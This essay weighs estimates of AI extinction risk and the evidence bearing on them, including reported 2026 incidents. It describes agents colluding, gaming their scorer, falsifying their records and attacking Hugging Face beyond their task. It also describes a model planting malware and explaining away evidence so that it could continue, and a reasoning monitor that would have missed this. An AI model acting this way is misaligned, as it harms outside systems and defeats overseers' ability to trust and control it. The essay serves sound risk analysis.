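An argument that falls short of proof can still make its conclusion more likely. But people who have studied AI for years disagree enormously about how likely extinction is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. The list puts Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, at 46%, with no condition or date. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes him as giving even odds, but only for doom shortly after AI reaches human level.

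Differences between the questions cannot explain a gap that wide, though. To judge a number, a reader needs to know how its author reached it. Some people multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises, others survey AI researchers, and others have experienced forecasters debate specialists.

### Multiplying the premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research.

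| Premise | Probability, if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
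| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises do not have to be independent, because each probability assumes that everything above it has happened. The last four probabilities multiply to about 10%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for a world where people can build such systems and strongly want to. That figure is more comparable than his overall 5% to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is also conditional, although Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

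An argument's conclusion can be uncertain even when each of its premises is likely. If six premises each have a 90% chance of being true, multiplying those chances gives the conclusion a chance of only 53%. For the conclusion to reach 95%, the lower end of the range Alexander attributes to MIRI's staff, each premise would need a probability of about 99%.

Carlsmith asked reviewers to assign their own probabilities to his premises. Soares's implied an overall probability of more than 75%, and Thorstad's implied less than one in a million. Splitting the argument into premises showed where the reviewers disagreed but did not bring their estimates closer together.

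Soares and Yudkowsky also think the method tends to produce numbers that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a standard example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him roughly even odds at each and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is far stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the sixth should be much better than even.

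Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of how people go wrong when they estimate a probability in stages. They do not revise their view enough after each stage, they forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and they drift towards middling probabilities. Anyone who lists enough stages can then make almost anything look improbable.

Listing everything an outcome requires makes it look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival. In a 2022 post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome with many requirements. Someone has to solve alignment, the state of the world has to allow a good use of AI, and the organisation that controls the AI has to use it well. With even odds on each (an invented figure), humanity would have a 12.5% chance of surviving.

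The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the method to reach one of the lower estimates among people who take the danger seriously. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described five things that could prevent catastrophe:

- nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent (10%);
- ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%);
- better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70%);
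- a near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down (60%);
- the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five safeguards to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even that is an insane risk for the world to run. He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and replies that he estimated each probability assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

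Harms answers that someone can say "assuming the earlier safeguards failed" without really imagining that they did. Bentham's Bulldog defends his figures partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, allowing for the general uncertainty of such claims. Harms uses an example to show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems a modest guess. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then 63%.

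The third safeguard on the list seems the most vulnerable to this objection. If ordinary training had failed badly, that would be evidence that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so better methods would look less promising too. For illustration, lowering his probability that those methods work from 70% to 30%, and his probability of a shutdown after a near miss from 60% to 40%, raises the final estimate from 2.6% to 9%.

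His 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. He separately gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Harms counts such misuse as doom from superintelligence because the book's title makes no exception for it. If the two figures do not overlap, they add up to more than 10%. Harms also objects that the 10% chance of nobody building superintelligence includes the chance of a global ban, so the low result cannot show that a ban is unnecessary.

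The multi-stage objection is a good reason to distrust a low product until it has been checked another way, such as by estimating the outcome in one step or by starting from what survival would require. The objection explains how 2.6% or 5% could be too low, but it doesn't support a very high probability. Someone who believes 95% still has to show why each premise is about 99% likely.

### Asking AI researchers

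Since 2016 Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. The newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from 2024. According to Alexander, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He cites the survey as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products, and it is good evidence for that purpose.

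Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly through the similar 2023 round. Her team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those contacted, 15% took part, for a total of 2,778. The computer then chose at random which of three questions about extinction each person saw:

- the chance of future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit;
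- the chance of a human inability to control future advanced AI causing it, also with no time limit;
- the chance of future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5% for the general question, 10% for the one about control and 5% for the one about the next century. These cannot all be right, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the same inconsistency a year earlier. Different people answered each version, and many of them chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

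The wording also makes it hard to see a trend. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So the 2024 figure of "over half" could reflect a substantial rise in concern or almost none.

Averages add to the confusion, since an advocate can honestly quote either the median or the mean and leave a very different impression. On the general question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is closer to what someone should believe if she trusts every respondent equally and has no other information.

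Most of the people invited did not respond, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the overall result was not produced by people with a strong interest in the topic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Grace's team had partly guarded against this by asking half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation before mentioning extinction.

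A more serious problem is that nobody knows which outcome the researchers had in mind. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" and asks what could be as bad as extinction. The survey's wording has the same weakness. Grace concedes that much of the 5% may refer to disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, and that calling it a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

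Benthall also asks what it means for AI to be the cause. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that someone would have invented a few years later anyway, AI would have brought the disaster forward, but it wouldn't have been the only thing that made it possible. One respondent might attribute all of that risk to AI, while another might attribute only part.

The word "catastrophe" can cover disasters much smaller than human extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if business continued as usual. But the examples given of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which civilisation would easily survive. The study did state the assumption behind these estimates. When the experts assumed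 instead that governments and companies would take practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median fell between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. People who come to hear about existential risk are more likely to be worried about it, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question. At a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. It is therefore incomplete to attribute any of these numbers simply to "experts".

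AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Knowing how to improve a model may help them judge whether engineers can control it, but it is much less help in predicting how governments would respond to a crisis or whether an AI could win a war.

### Setting forecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to get round this by recruiting superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022, 89 of them joined 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers for a tournament lasting several months. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally in mixed teams where they tried to persuade each other. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

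The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity, with medians of about 2% and 12% respectively. The gap between the groups barely narrowed after months of argument in which participants could win prizes for persuading others.

The institute then selected 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work through their disagreement for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found would be expected to close only a small part of the gap between them.

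The two groups came much closer to agreeing when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave AI about a 30% chance of causing disaster, and the worried group about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become so powerful and how quickly people would adapt. Someone who reads only the figures for 2100 could wrongly conclude that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

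The institute's newer panel of AI experts, started in 2025, mostly forecasts nearer events, such as what AI systems will be able to do by 2030. Those forecasts are easier to check, but they do not replace the old estimates of extinction risk, which predate GPT-4.

| Group | Outcome and period | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
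| Sceptics after eight weeks of debate, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants in the same debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The tournament had a great advantage over a survey, because people had to explain their forecasts to someone who disagreed. But superforecasters earn that title by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years. It is uncertain how much of that skill carries over to a unique event many decades away.

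### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest only on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid with a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI.

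We also can't identify the better forecasters by checking their predictions against what happens. If one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, the most likely outcome under either estimate is that humanity survives. There will be only one case to check, and it would take hundreds of similar ones to show which forecaster was better.

Pinker, who has called such estimates "moods with decimal points", remarks that Alexander's range for extinction by AI is higher than a betting market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Traders in that market will lose money in 2028 if they misjudge Rubio's chances. Estimates of extinction lack this check, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity had died out.

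An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute also supports the critics. When researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. That reduction would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found the effect, and that a researcher who believed the chance was minuscule would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas careful thought should lower the estimate if it were just a mistake. This is a fair defence of the AI researchers' answers, but the public's answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

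Grace gives two reasons to collect guesses anyway. First, the surveys refute the once-common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, even if the exact figures are unreliable. Second, every policy is a bet on the future. A government that declines to regulate AI because the probabilities are too uncertain is still acting as though the risk were low enough to accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points, since they favour measures that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. Grace says that the forecasts should prompt more careful analysis and that nobody should act on the exact numbers. The remaining dispute is over burdensome measures that make sense only if the risk is high. A lawmaker considering one of those has to judge how high the risk is, and refusing to write down a number would make that judgement harder to criticise but no better.

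Irving defends his 50% differently, saying that it only reflects unresolved disputes about AI. But unresolved disputes do not automatically imply a probability of 50%. Suppose there were two independent disputes, each with a 50% chance of turning out badly. The probability of disaster would be 25% if it required both to turn out badly, and 75% if either one were enough. Someone who says 50% because she cannot tell is still assuming something about how the disputes combine, and it is reasonable to ask her what that assumption is.

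### Giving a range instead

Many people prefer a range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, and the philosopher Will MacAskill gives 1–40% for a takeover by AI. A range stops readers from treating a rough judgement as a measurement, and it can show which assumptions matter most. For example, Carlsmith's three most disputed premises concern the difficulty of building safe systems, the trillion-dollar damage and the permanent loss of power. Lowering the probability of each by 20 percentage points turns his 5% into about 0.9%, and raising each by 20 points turns it into about 15%. If changes of that size are reasonable, it matters little whether the headline figure is 5% or 6%.

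A range is only useful if its author explains what it means. MacAskill's 1–40% could mean that he would not be surprised to settle on any number in between after more thought, or that he considers anyone whose estimate falls within those limits reasonable. The ends are also judgements, and a speaker can avoid ever being wrong by setting them far enough apart.

A wide range of estimates does not mean that the risk is probably near the bottom. Someone who thinks 1% and 40% are equally likely to be the right estimate should act as if the risk were about 20%. For some policies, where the risk falls in the range will not matter, because they are worth adopting at both ends or at neither.

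### Arguing for a conclusion without a number

Harms thinks critics who call Yudkowsky and Soares's book overconfident have misread it. He says the book argues for its conclusion but doesn't argue that readers should be more than 90% confident in it. He says Yudkowsky and Soares's own pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a non-expert would be mistaken to become as sure as they are after reading one short book.

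He is right that a claim can be true even if the published case for it is incomplete, and that showing the authors are too confident does not show they are wrong. He also points out that people can be too confident in either direction. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 2.6% is more than 97% sure that misalignment will not destroy humanity.

The authors call the outcome an "easy call", which is a claim about probability even though it gives no percentage. Their years of failed attempts are evidence, but most readers can know of them only secondhand. Readers then have to weigh that account against the views of other people with long experience of the problem, including Christiano, who puts the odds at about even.

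If Harms is right about how sure a reader should be, the authors also have to win support for their proposal to stop building superintelligence from people who are much less certain than they are.

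## Testing the claim against events and past predictions

Anyone can check what AI systems have done so far and who predicted it, while few readers can check Yudkowsky and Soares's years of failed attempts to make AI safe. Nobody can test the whole claim in advance, and if it is true, nobody will survive to confirm it. But consequences of its premises should show up earlier, in systems too weak to kill anyone.

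An observation supports a claim only if it was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the claim a 20% chance and then hears that an AI has broken into another company's computers. If she thinks such a break-in was 90% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, her confidence should rise to about 27%. If she thinks it was only 10% likely if the claim is false, her confidence should rise to about 69%. Two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about how strongly it supports the claim, because one of them thought it was likely even if the claim is false.

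A test result can justify raising confidence in the claim only if a different result would have lowered it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that AI threatens human survival and thinks the next model is equally likely to misbehave or not. If finding misbehaviour would raise her confidence to 60%, finding none must lower it to 40%.

Near-certainty of extinction rests mainly on three claims, and each has some observable consequences:

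| Claim | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training almost always gives AI deadly goals | Better-trained models still pursue unwanted aims and hide them | Models behave as intended in unfamiliar settings, even when they seem to think nobody is watching |
| AI would defeat people who have AI help | AI systems join forces against their operators | AI monitors reliably catch and stop systems as capable as themselves |
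| Lessons from weaker systems will not carry over | Fixes fail on the next generation | Researchers correctly predict how the next generation will behave |

### What people say would change their minds

Some sceptics have said what would change their minds. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that governments should wait for evidence of harm before restricting AI, and then act firmly. In *It’s worse*, Gans (2026) accepted that this argument obliged him to change his mind when the evidence arrived. He wrote that it had arrived in August 2026, much sooner than he had imagined.

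The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters found no event that would settle much of their disagreement. One of the most useful questions was whether, before 2030, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to satisfy. They ask doubters to write a hopeful story, which would not be an observation. They distrust both people's judgement of alignment methods and lessons from weaker systems, so a laboratory could report little that would reassure them.

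### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

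The agents mostly tried to find ways to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they could produce the right answers by cheating, but they acted as if the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsehoods of this kind.

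In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that she had expected something much smaller. She had assumed that either a few agents had escaped separately or OpenAI had set them up to work together. She calls the attack a major warning shot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible.

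Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most disturbed by the agents' communication and apparent selflessness, and wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". The agents' teamwork weakens the hope that people could rely on some AI systems to restrain others. But one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. The agents also shared an aim, since a general way to cheat would help them all. The attack is therefore good evidence that copies of a model may collude, but much weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would.

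The opposing view is that this was an ordinary security failure. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Another intrusion prompted Korman (2026) to make the argument more broadly in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government found no evidence that anyone's health records had been exposed. Korman thinks mundane failures like this one are the real danger, and that people who fear extinction make it worse by treating alignment as the only hope and neglecting security.

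Korman is right that better security could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face whatever the agents were after, but poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of them tried to get in. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and many recognised that doing so was outside their task. At least one called the attack malicious and did not take part. The incident therefore supports the modest premise that training sometimes produces unwanted goals. The goal in this case was a passing score, so readers who already knew that AI systems cheat on tests have less reason to revise their views.

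Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as opposed to the automated scorer. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes less comforting incidents from 2026, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator, and agents in a British government test invented human identities to manipulate people. Moody still objects to the word "rogue" because it misleadingly treats software like a person.

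OpenAI chose the dates and topics the investigation covered, and could remove confidential information. The investigation excluded similar behaviour during training, which had begun in May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of it. They probably missed some misconduct, so the report is better evidence that the agents did something than that they didn't.

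### Anthropic changes its mind about its own models

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It found a fourth in August. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercises connected. Because the models kept writing that everything was simulated, the company at first described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

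By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers then reran the model from several points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the work leading up to it, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

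The other two cases it studied closely were milder. One model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the scene. The other identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission.

Some details support the pessimists. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This is a small example of the undetected failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

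Other findings are more reassuring. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. In a replica of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In a separate test, more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. A rate of 30% is still alarming, and the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. Even so, someone who expects developers to learn from mistakes would predict change in this direction.

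Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its models look, but its second assessment is harsher than its first, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Its reversal also weakens the view that these events were purely technical failures. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* classed both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as containment failures on 31 July, before METR had reported on the OpenAI case and before Anthropic had reassessed its own.

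The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more such cases across all the major AI companies. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, however, METR does not conclude that the agents have coherent long-term goals. The agents cheat and hide it when a task is hard and nobody is watching closely, which is some way short of plotting to take over.

### How fast AI is improving

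The case for near-certainty also depends on how fast AI improves. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

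In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Better models come from two sources: more computing power for training, and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each:

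speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work × speed-up in experimental computing)

Without more computing power for experiments, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that researchers must work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her simplified model, and people often judge their own productivity poorly.

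Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. This qualification is easily left out, as when Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the type of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that measurement is also becoming less reliable.

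Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which deserves some trust because METR took no payment and disclosed the removals.

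The estimate makes a sudden leap in ability more plausible, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But the speed of progress is not evidence about an AI's goals, and the same tools could speed up safety research. METR judges acceleration separately from catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but suspects that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

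### What the experiments add up to

Before the summer of 2026, most evidence of misalignment came from laboratory experiments. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 such studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They looked for eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. For each study, they asked whether it really measured the property, whether it covered every aspect of that property and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

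They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade rates the evidence, not the probability, and means that the evidence points towards danger but has serious weaknesses. Deception had the broadest support. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory, and the best study of whether models understand their own situation suggested that they did not. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

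A pessimist can note that several of the properties were becoming more pronounced, and that the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. A sceptic can reply that the review selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found only weak support. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause, so he is unlikely to have graded the evidence harshly out of hostility to the idea.

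The incidents of 2026 partly fill the gap that the review identified, because they had real victims and nobody staged them to provoke misconduct. But they came from hacking exercises, some of which had no legitimate solution, so they still provide little evidence about how often AI misbehaves in ordinary work.

### Whether weak systems tell us anything about strong ones

A model may behave well because it has good goals or because it cannot yet get away with anything else. It may also recognise a test. Mythos 5's answers depended partly on who it thought would see them, as it was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would. A stronger system will also have options that weaker ones never had. For these reasons, many pessimists think good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave (the transfer problem).

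Uuk and colleagues accept much of this. They write that weak evidence about present systems does not limit the danger from stronger ones. They also think researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because doing so would itself be dangerous.

Critics, including Mechanize in its essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that such reasoning makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Korman finds a similar problem in the definition of superintelligence. If the word means an AI clever enough to get round any security control, such an AI is uncontrollable by definition, and no improvement in security could count against the claim. A definition based only on outperforming the best humans avoids this problem, since it leaves open whether people could contain such an AI.

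A claim can be hard to refute and still be true. But the transfer problem limits how confident anyone can be, because it applies to bad behaviour as well as good. Someone who dismisses the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors on the grounds that these models are too weak to matter cannot treat the attack on Hugging Face as strong evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

Bad behavior is somewhat stronger evidence than good behavior, though, because a model with bad goals might behave well to avoid detection, while one with good goals has no reason to attack a stranger's computers. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a safety test 90% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. A pass would then be almost no evidence of safety, but a dangerous model would be twice as likely as a safe one to fail. Better tests would catch more dangerous models by giving them a believable chance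 to misbehave unseen. Researchers could also publish predictions about the next generation of models before training it. If those predictions kept coming true across large jumps in ability, the transfer problem would gradually become less serious.

### Who predicted what

In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to arrive by around 2010 and destroy humanity unless someone built a friendly superintelligence first. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel cited this in 2022 as a reason not to defer to him. Yudkowsky has long asked readers to disregard what he wrote in those years. A failed forecast made at about 20 is weak evidence about a man in his forties, but this one has some relevance because he is again predicting that a sudden technical breakthrough will kill everyone, and self-copying microscopic factories reappear in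 the Sable story.

Pinker, by contrast, doubted AI's progress, and Alexander traces those doubts back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Models soon overcame such failures. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, but they do show that Pinker repeatedly treated temporary weaknesses as lasting ones.

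*AI 2027* has a more mixed record. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone. By late 2025 progress looked slower than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo was talking about 2030 rather than 2027.

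The estimates then shifted back toward earlier dates. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In the update, they put the chance of AI outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

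Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So far, then, *AI 2027* has predicted the speed of progress better than many well-informed people. But an estimate of acceleration at one company is also the main evidence for its updated dates, so those dates do not independently confirm that AI is accelerating. The AI it predicts for 2027 has also not arrived yet.

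A good record of predicting AI's abilities makes someone more credible about what AI will be able to do and when. Extinction also depends on what goals AI acquires and how people respond, and the record on those questions is much thinner. Suppose a reader is so impressed by the forecasting record behind *AI 2027* that she raises the chance of anyone building superintelligence this century from 40% to 80%. If she still thinks it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone (these numbers are also invented), her estimate of extinction from superintelligence doubles from 4% to 8%, but her view of Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim has not changed.

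The people who predicted misbehaviour also deserve some credit on goals, because they had long warned that AI would pursue its targets in unintended ways and try to conceal it. That counts in favour of their theory of training, but the theory also predicts that a superintelligence would have deadly goals, and nobody has yet been able to check that prediction.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

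Past safety warnings offer examples for both sides of the argument. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it without any obvious disaster. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

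GPT-2 shows that AI experts can worry too early, and *Challenger* shows that specialists can be right when their superiors find the warning inconvenient. Neither shows how often such warnings come true. An advocate who collects only ignored warnings, or a sceptic who collects only false alarms, will give a misleading picture of how reliable warnings are. Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a warning was right, because people acted on it and may have prevented the disaster.

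Sceptics also point out that every past prediction of human extinction has failed. That is good reason to distrust the methods behind those predictions, but it is weaker evidence against the risk of extinction than it seems. Nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction, so the list would contain only failures even if some of the warnings had described a serious risk.

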